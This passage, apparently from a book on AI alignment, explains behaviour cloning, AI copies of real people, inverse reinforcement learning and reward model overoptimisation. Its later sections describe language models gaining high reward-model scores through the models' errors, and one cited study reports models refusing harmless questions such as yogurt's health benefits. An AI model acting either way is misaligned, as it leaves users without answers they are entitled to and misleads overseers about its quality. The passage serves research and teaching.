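*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this growth comes from how trainers score the copy. For the previous fourteen years, the usual conclusion had been that any copy trained only on old records must suffer from it. The older analysis counts wrong decisions, while the 2024 paper uses the logarithmic loss, which is also standard for language models. Under this loss, a copy that gave probability p to what the person actually did gets a penalty of −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

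The penalties for a series of decisions add up to −ln of the probability that the copy gave to the whole series. Training therefore fits whole series, including the way each decision leads to the next. With n recorded series and N candidate copies to choose from, one of which matches the person exactly, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

D measures the distance between the copy's behaviour and the person's over the whole series. If someone marks each series from 0 to 1, the copy's average mark will be at most D below the person's. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded series and δ = 0.01, D is about 0.06. The formula does not include the length T, so a long task is no worse than a short one by this measure.

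If every decision can add its own loss, the total loss grows with the number of decisions, T, but not with T² when the person always does the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when people's choices are partly random, growth with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. They also tested copies of programs that controlled a simulated walker or played an Atari game. The copies' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, and the results for generating text were broadly similar.

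This applies to a copy of Anna only under two conditions. First, each of the n recordings must be as long as the task, so a copy that must deliberate for a century would need many recordings of Anna deliberating for a century. Second, one of the candidate copies must be exactly right, which is very unlikely when the candidates are settings of a neural network and the original is a human being.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when no candidate is exactly right. Even if the best candidate is very close to the person, ordinary training may choose a worse one whose D² grows in proportion to the length of the series. If the best available D² is 0.0001, training might give about 0.01 after 100 steps and reach the maximum after 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The records contain enough information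 to avoid this, but Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely for one simple family of models, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

Errors can be worse still when the copied behaviour is physical movement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary smoothly, like the pressure on a brake pedal. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. A judge that answers in words should avoid this problem because it chooses from a finite vocabulary.

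### Language-model copies of real people

One commenter told Wyeth that a group of friends was already making approximate uploads by giving a language model a very long description of a person. Wyeth doubted that such copies would behave like the person in new situations. He had doubts even about further training an existing model on one person's data, and he trusted a written description less.

Social scientists have tested copies of this kind by comparing them with the people they copy. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. A language model was given each person's interview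 and asked to predict their answers.

The best-known result from the 2024 version is 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a discussion of AI copies of personalities, points out that this is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. A copy built only from facts such as age, sex and race scored about 70% on the same scale.

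A 2026 revision, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the plain percentages:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the target questions | 75.2% |
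| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The combined copy's score of 72.8 is 92% of 79.5, the score for people's agreement with themselves. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale without using any information about the individual. The combined copy therefore achieves only about two-thirds of the possible improvement over that baseline.

Park and colleagues found that the interviews contain direct answers to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Such inferences depend on knowing which circumstances usually go together in people's lives, and that knowledge would help little with a question that nobody has ever faced.

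### How well the copy knows one person

A model can be accurate on average and still be poor at telling people apart. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, on topics such as attitudes towards hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. They made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The participants and their twins then answered the same new questions.

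Accuracy was one minus the average gap between the person's answers and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Demographic facts alone gave 0.746, so adding hundreds of the person's own answers barely improved accuracy.

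The correlation between people and their twins, which measures how well the twins put people in the right order, was about 0.20. With demographic facts alone it was 0.145, so the personal answers did help with ordering. For example, if one person answers 2 and another answers 4, a model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. With the personal answers added, it might predict 3 and 5, which gets the order right but leaves each prediction still wrong by one point.

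Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23. They also tried Centaur, a version of the open model Llama trained to predict human behaviour, and it did worse than the general-purpose GPT model. This is evidence against the idea that training on many people's choices produces a good basis for copying one person, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the older Llama model or the way they presented the questions may explain the result.

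The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. Their combined copies matched the actual person 73% of the time and matched a generic copy, built with no information about the person, 64% of the time. Copies built from demographic facts matched the generic copy more often than the person. The newer model and the different questions may each account for some of the difference between the two studies. Peng and colleagues used new experiments on many subjects, while this comparison used a standard attitude survey.

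Even the better copies were poor at predicting choices with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined copies had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not what they do when generosity costs them money. A judge built from interviews might therefore reflect Anna's opinion of herself rather than her behaviour. That would be a copying error if the designers wanted to copy her as she is, but it is not clearly a fault, since some people would rather be judged by their ideals.

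### Errors that lean one way

Many of the twins' errors were systematic, so combining thousands of twins would not make up for their individual inaccuracy. On average, the twins' mean answer to a question differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A random sample of about eight people would have a typical error of the same size. Sampling a thousand people would reduce the typical error to about 0.03, but with a thousand twins it would stay near 0.35.

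Some of these errors concern the values a judge would apply. Peng and colleagues found that the twins trusted other people more than their originals did, were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. The twins also tended to know more and reason better than their originals. In a new experiment, they did not show people's usual tendency to stick with a preselected option, but they showed it strongly in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data. Testing them only on famous experiments would therefore have wrongly suggested that they shared this tendency.

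Richer information reduces some of these errors. In the study by Park and colleagues, adding interviews and survey answers to the demographic facts roughly halved the average bias, from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16. It did not reduce the copies' excessive rationality in the economic games.

Errors can also affect some people more than others. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and higher incomes. With the combined information in the newer study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, slightly less than the variation in people's own consistency over two weeks. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

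Copies can make more mistakes about a group's members and still get the group's average right. When Park and colleagues tested for a political lean, the combined copies were only 0.01 standard deviations too conservative. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models can predict which way groups differ in their opinions, giving half a mark when a model predicted no difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9% and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 80.9%. Guessing would score about 50%, and a simple statistical model based on demographic facts scored 76.8%. If designers combined such copies into a judge for a whole population, errors in direction would make some groups count in favour of things their members oppose more than other people do.

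## Preferences inferred from choices

A perfect imitation of Anna would copy any bad habits she has, such as smoking or oversleeping. Designers who want an AI to pursue what Anna wants, instead of repeating what she does, have to infer her wants from her behaviour. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward.

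*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes several advantages of an inferred reward over a copy of a person's behaviour. The reward can guide an AI more capable than the person, it can apply in situations where nobody has watched the person act, and it is often much shorter than a full description of the behaviour. For example, a recording of Anna's drive to work is little use when the road is closed, but an AI that knows where she wants to go can find another route.

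### The rule that links wants to actions

An algorithm can infer nothing from a choice until it assumes how choices depend on wants. If it assumed that Anna always takes the best option, a single slip would contradict it. Most algorithms therefore assume only that people choose better options more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and R(a) is the reward it brings. Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses what she wants. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest reward.

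Suppose tea is worth 2 to Anna and coffee is worth 1. With β = 1 she chooses tea about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. To work backwards, the algorithm starts from the frequencies. If Anna chooses tea 73% of the time, then

β × [R(tea) − R(coffee)] = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

Anna's choices reveal only the strength of her preference multiplied by how carefully she follows it, so she may have a slight preference that she follows carefully or a strong one that she follows carelessly. An AI can ignore the difference if it only has to bring her a drink, but not if it has to weigh her preference for tea against someone else's preference for coffee.

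When one decision leads to another, R(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, usually with later rewards counted less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers also apply the rule to direct comparisons between options, which is how it comes to be used in training networks on people's ratings.

The rule allows only random mistakes, which become rarer the worse they are. Many human mistakes follow a different pattern.

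### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman, Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route. The route passes a doughnut shop, where she stops and eats.

They explain this with hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the impatience. Suppose k is 1, a café meal is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is four minutes away and the café six:

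- doughnut: 6 / (1 + 4) = 1.2
- café: 10 / (1 + 6) ≈ 1.4

So she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut has no delay and the café is still two minutes off:

- doughnut: 6 / (1 + 0) = 6
- café: 10 / (1 + 2) ≈ 3.3

Now she prefers the doughnut, although her tastes have not changed. An algorithm that treats her as rational apart from random slips infers that she wants doughnuts because she eats them. An AI whose goal is built from that inference might have a box of doughnuts delivered to her house every morning.

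Evans and colleagues compared two models using three trips by the same person, who ate at a doughnut shop twice and a café once. The model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. Their own model, which allows for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought so too, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that most people inferred a preference for the café, but it suggests that they don't simply count visits.

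Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict her smoking accurately and still miss what she values. An upload of her would at least keep her wish to quit and might act on it after further reflection, whereas a reward function inferred from her choices may include only her desire to smoke.

Besides temptation, ignorance or a mistaken belief can explain why a choice doesn't match a person's preferences. In another experiment, each participant saw one of two trips and did not know what the walker believed. In one, he ended up at a doughnut shop, and some participants suggested he hadn't known a nearer one was open. In the other, he took a long way round to the café. Some participants thought he had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed, in which case he may have liked noodles best. But he may instead have wanted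 the café all along and taken the long way to avoid passing the doughnut shop.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm done by irrational behaviour with the harm done by misreading it. In one of their examples, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a poor reward nearby because she cannot see a better one further off. Under the Boltzmann rule, her path is evidence that the two are worth about the same. Over many simulated tasks, using the wrong model of the person damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. An algorithm given the correct type of irrationality could sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. In the tea example, someone who never errs would choose tea every time, whether she liked it slightly more or much more, so only occasional lapses give any clue to the strength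 of her preference.

### Three sets of wants that fit the same behaviour

Knowing the type of irrationality is therefore very valuable, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm can't learn it from behaviour alone.

They give the algorithm every advantage by supposing that it already knows what Anna would do in every possible situation. Call this complete pattern of behaviour π. They also define a planner, p, as whatever turns Anna's wants into actions, including all her biases. If her wants are R, then

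p(R) = π

The algorithm knows π and has to find both p and R. Suppose that Anna takes an umbrella whenever it rains. At least three explanations fit:

1. Anna is rational and wants to stay dry. Her planner p picks the action with the most reward, and R rewards dryness.
2. Anna is anti-rational and wants to get wet. Her planner, −p, picks the action with the least reward, and her reward is −R. The action that does least to get her wet is to take the umbrella. In symbols, (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.
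3. Anna is indifferent. Her planner produces π whatever the reward is, and her reward is zero everywhere.

All three predict the same action in every situation, so no further observation can tell us which is right. Asking Anna would not help either, because her answer is also an action in π. The anti-rational Anna would say that she likes to stay dry, since that answer is the least likely to get her wet.

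The third planner ignores the reward, so it fits any reward. Anna's behaviour therefore rules out nothing about what she wants unless somebody adds an assumption about how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

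### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach here, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the shortest-program measure in Christiano's definition of H.

Take any planner and reward that together produce Anna's behaviour. A program that describes them becomes a program that describes the behaviour if someone adds a short instruction to run the planner on the reward:

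K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Here c is the length of the extra instruction. A program for the behaviour becomes a description of the indifferent Anna with another short addition, which amounts to "do this whatever the reward":

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

Together, these give

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The indifferent Anna is therefore always within a few bits of the simplest explanation.

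A model in which Anna is anti-rational, and picks what she least prefers, is about as simple as one in which she is rational. An instruction to choose the smallest number is no longer than an instruction to choose the largest, and a list of penalties is no longer than a list of rewards. Favoring the simpler model therefore doesn't determine whether an AI should keep Anna dry or soak her.

The proof needs a reasonable programming language, since a rigged one could encode the right answer as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate explanations are simple, but they acknowledge that they only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complicated. They support the conjecture by arguing that a sensible account of Anna must contain a great deal of detail about her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected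 how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each product and each person.

Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People who heard an argument about a puzzle in decision theory sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational. A description of Anna's wants and errors would partly reflect the writer's background. The conjecture seems likely, but the confusion between R and −R does not depend on it.

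### What more data would leave unsolved

Christiano reached a similar position less formally. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered the problem wide open.

He argues that extra data would improve accuracy, which is the aim in most of machine learning, but a perfectly accurate model of Anna would reproduce her mistakes too. To do better than her, an AI needs to know which parts of her behaviour to discard, and that information comes entirely from the model of her mistakes. Accuracy can't show which model of her mistakes is right, because two models can predict exactly the same behaviour and classify different parts of it as mistakes.

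Christiano also doubted that a principled answer exists. A scientist who asked what the human brain optimises might well conclude that it optimises reproductive success, which is not what Anna means by her values. Simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational, but he did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

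Another, more hopeful researcher asked him to imagine intelligent aliens with unfamiliar values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied these aliens for generations, with the aliens' full cooperation, they would surely learn what the aliens valued. An AI could use whatever method those people used. If no method existed, it would be hard to see how people ever understand each other.

Christiano replied that people may have no fixed preferences to find, because their wants can conflict, change over time and depend on the options in front of them. He gave the example of a committee that has not yet reached a sensible compromise. To say what the committee wants, someone would have to work out what it would decide after more discussion, which is not in the record of its votes.

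The hopeful researcher thought that people's preferences could be inferred from the choices they make after long reflection. Someone who trusts homeopathy may choose a homeopathic pill when she is in a hurry and a conventional one once she has had time to study the evidence. Both choices make sense if she wants to get well. Relying on considered choices brings this approach quite close to Christiano's own definition, and it has the same difficulty, because nobody has records of what people choose after very long reflection.

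A third participant pointed out that designers get no feedback on the values a model infers. If the model wrongly predicts that Anna will catch the 8:15 train, they find out when she isn't on it, but if it wrongly concludes that she values punctuality for its own sake, they may never find out.

### Assumptions that might be enough

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and still hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, would determine the rest.

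Some modest assumptions remove the worst cases. If the algorithm assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, it rules out the anti-rational Anna. If it also assumes that people usually mean it when they call one of their own choices a mistake, the smoker's wish to quit counts as evidence about her values. But Alice's lunch depends on exactly how often each assumption holds and how much weight a regret should have against a habit, and the assumptions don't specify either.

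Designers could instead list the known biases and build each one into the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a list would be limited by current psychology, and that omitting a bias would lead to wrong inferences. They favour resource-rational models, which assume that people make good use of limited time and thought. On that view, many biases are shortcuts that usually work, and a single principle could account for a long list of them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and note that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

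### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any assumption simple enough to write down will be somewhat wrong about real people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model of the person leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of how a person acts can lead to a large error in what an algorithm infers the person wants. It has been proved that, for any task in which actions vary smoothly, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a real person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose wants the algorithm would get badly wrong. This is true even though the recorded actions are the ones that person was most likely to take.

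A dial that runs from 0 to 1 illustrates their construction. Some people like high settings and others like low ones. The algorithm observes somebody choose exactly 0.83 and infers that the person likes high settings. But suppose that people who like very low settings are also drawn to 0.83, and are a billion times more likely to choose it than the model predicts. If this attraction covers a narrow enough range of settings, it hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the model remains almost perfect and fails only at the setting the algorithm happened to observe.

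Hong and colleagues consider such a person very unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide with the data. They also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities differ from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The reward error is the squared distance between the numbers that define the inferred reward and those that define the true one. The constant c measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. If c is 0.001, the limit is 20, which is useless when the unknown number lies between 0 and 1.

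The bound holds only if the choice rule is "strongly log-concave". Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they describe a simple navigation task where it fails. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could unknowingly infer a catastrophically wrong reward.

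For a short-sighted person, they could also limit D itself in terms of the error in the algorithm's estimate of her patience. Patience is measured by the discount factor, γ, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, D can reach about 0.3 if the algorithm uses a γ of 0.50 when the true value is 0.49, but 400 if it uses 0.99 when the true value is 0.98. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who care about the distant future, as anyone judging an AI's long-term plans ought to.

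The experiments were more reassuring than the worst case. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the player improved. The ten people who provided real data for the game tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed they were experts would infer the wrong position for the pad. This error shrank steadily as Hong and colleagues changed the model from an expert player to one more like these people. The only unknown in the game's reward was a single number, the position of the pad. Describing Anna's values would take many more numbers, and each could have a different error.

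### Which errors the usual rules tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard rules are robust to, assuming unlimited data. They used two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward to make the same plan best as the true reward does, and the stronger requires it to rank every possible plan in the same order.

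They examined three rules. Perfect optimality assumes the person never errs. The Boltzmann rule is the one given above. Maximum causal entropy assumes the person seeks reward while keeping her choices as random as she can, with a weight that sets how much randomness counts.

| Assumed rule | Errors tolerated if the best plan must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
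| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann rule performs best. It can identify the best plan even if Anna makes almost any kind of mistake, provided that her most frequent choice in each situation is the best one. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she usually goes into the doughnut shop when she would do better to stay out. The rule can therefore handle errors that scatter around the right answer, but it fails when a systematic error is so strong that the person usually makes the wrong choice.

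None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose Anna chooses a treat today over a benefit next year. If the algorithm assumes that she values next year's rewards at 90% of today's, it infers that the benefit is worth less than 1.11 times the treat. If she really values them at 50%, the benefit could be worth nearly twice as much as the treat. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

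The rules also fail if the algorithm is wrong about the effects of actions. Even if it makes no error about Anna, a reward that leads to the right plan in one environment may lead to the wrong one where actions have different effects. This matters for a powerful AI, which can do things that Anna never could. Two rewards may rank all of her options the same way but rank the AI's options for using a planet differently, so this is the most serious type of extrapolation error.

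These results treat an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so even a tiny discrepancy counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measures how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation first removes differences between the rewards that could never affect the ranking of plans. It then scales what remains of each reward to the same length and takes half the distance between the results. Two rewards that rank all plans identically are at distance 0, and a reward and its exact opposite are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate concluded that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors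 in the inferred reward.

They also criticised Hong and colleagues' measure, which compares the numbers in the two rewards directly. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for bringing Anna tea are numerically almost equal, but the first leads an AI to bring the tea and the second leads it to withhold the tea. They added that Hong and colleagues had assumed a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and had not established that log-concavity normally holds.

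Part of the disagreement arises because the results cover different ranges of rewards. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds over a very wide range. In their 2022 paper, they noted that some of their negative results can disappear when the range is narrow. For example, a wrong discount factor may do no harm if only one event in the environment can carry a reward. The Lunar Lander experiment had a similarly narrow range, with one pad to find. Its good results are fair evidence about tasks where designers already know nearly everything the person wants, but much weaker evidence about tasks where they know little.

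### Learning the mistakes

An algorithm could try to learn a person's biases along with her wants. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning general biases from people's behaviour across many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, which is roughly what one would expect from the impossibility proof.

Prior knowledge can enter through an algorithm's starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one method as promising, in which the algorithm starts with a noisily rational planner and then adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. The algorithm never reaches the anti-rational Anna, because she is too far from the starting point, but it could still get Alice's preferences wrong. A small change to Alice's planner and a small change to her tastes may explain her choice of lunch equally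 well, and the starting point determines which one the algorithm selects.

Designers can also study people in tasks whose goal the designers already know. The researchers knew where the ten Lunar Lander players were trying to land, so the players' misjudgement of gravity was plainly an error rather than a preference. An algorithm that learned this error could allow for it when the same players were aiming for a pad whose position it didn't know. To use this method for Anna's values, designers would have to assume that she errs in the same way when deciding how to live as when playing a game with a known goal.

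## Optimising a fixed reward model

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback rarely try to separate what people want from the mistakes people make. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models are already in everyday use, so researchers can study their errors by experiment.

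### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers give it an extra output that produces a single number, the score. As with the backflip clips, raters mark the better of two answers, and training adjusts the network until the gap between its scores predicts their choices. For answers y and y′ with scores r(y) and r(y′),

P(a rater prefers y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

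This is the Boltzmann rule from the example of Anna's tea and coffee, applied to two answers. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them.

The developers then stop training the reward model and optimise the language model against it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Neither method changes the reward model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it scores an answer. The reward model is therefore fixed, and the language model can't tamper with it. But both methods search for high-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

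*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models trained on two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them low ones.

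### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose that an answer's score U is its true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 answers scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

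To find how much of that is true value, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

average V when U = u: u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two variances are equal here, so half the score, about 2.3, is true value and the other half is error. A perfect judge would have found an answer worth 3.24.

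A less accurate reward model produces a higher winning score. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, the winning score rises to about 7.2, but only a fifth of that, about 1.45, is true value.

In this example, however, more searching never does harm. The best of a million answers would score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4, which is well below the score but still better than a smaller search would give. Overoptimisation, where the true value starts to fall as the score rises, requires a different kind of error.

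### Rare, very large errors

On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the average is practically impossible. Extreme values are more likely in financial returns, and an investor can lose more in one day than in many ordinary months. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how such errors affect optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As a rough illustration, suppose that one answer in 500 has an enormous error, anywhere from 50 to 5,000, and the rest have ordinary errors. A batch of 1,000 answers has an 86% chance of containing at least one enormous error, and the answer with the largest error will then score highest. Its true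 value will be 0 on average, the same as for an answer picked at random. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average true value gained by choosing only answers above some score approaches zero as that score rises.

Developers often try to contain errors by limiting how far training moves the language model from its starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

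KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

With heavy-tailed errors, a language model can gain a very high average score at a very small divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A trained model that produces an error above 1,000 one time in a hundred adds at least 10 to its average score, with a divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead produces an error above a million one time in 100,000, it adds at least as much with a divergence of about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their true value has barely changed. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, an error above 1,000 would be so improbable that producing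 one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two openly available reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A program that searched for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. The scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. The researchers could measure only the scores, not the errors, although heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. They also searched only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and warned that future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

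Light-tailed errors can still cause trouble if their size depends on an answer's true value. In one example, the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but erratic about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet selecting hard for high scores favours middling answers, because nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers that the model overrates.

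### A judge that is usually right

Developers normally test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of what this test can miss. In the example, a language model can give three answers, A, B and C. The reward model's score weights true quality at 60% and an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, at 40%. Only C, the worst answer, has this feature, which counts as 1 for C and 0 for A and B.

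Optimisation multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Share at the start | Share with λ = 0.1 | Share with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | almost 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

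Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from B to A. Strong optimisation makes the model usually give C, the worst answer. If testers drew pairs of different answers from the starting model, the reward model would judge about 92% of the pairs correctly and go wrong only on those that included C.

The test fails because optimisation changes which answers the reward model has to score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that public benchmarks for reward models often contain answers very different from those the language model produces during training. A reward model can also be highly accurate overall while failing systematically on one type of prompt or for a minority of raters, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory.

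Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. Nobody can write down people's true preferences, so they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, then optimised a language model against each copy and scored it with the model treated as the truth. More accurate copies tended to give better results. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means accuracy predicts the order perfectly. But copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

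Testing reward models on answers from the language model about to be optimised did not consistently improve predictions of the result. One possible reason is that those answers came from the model before optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy predicted the result better when the tests compared very good answers with average ones, which is closer to what the reward model has to judge late in training.

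### The gold-model experiment

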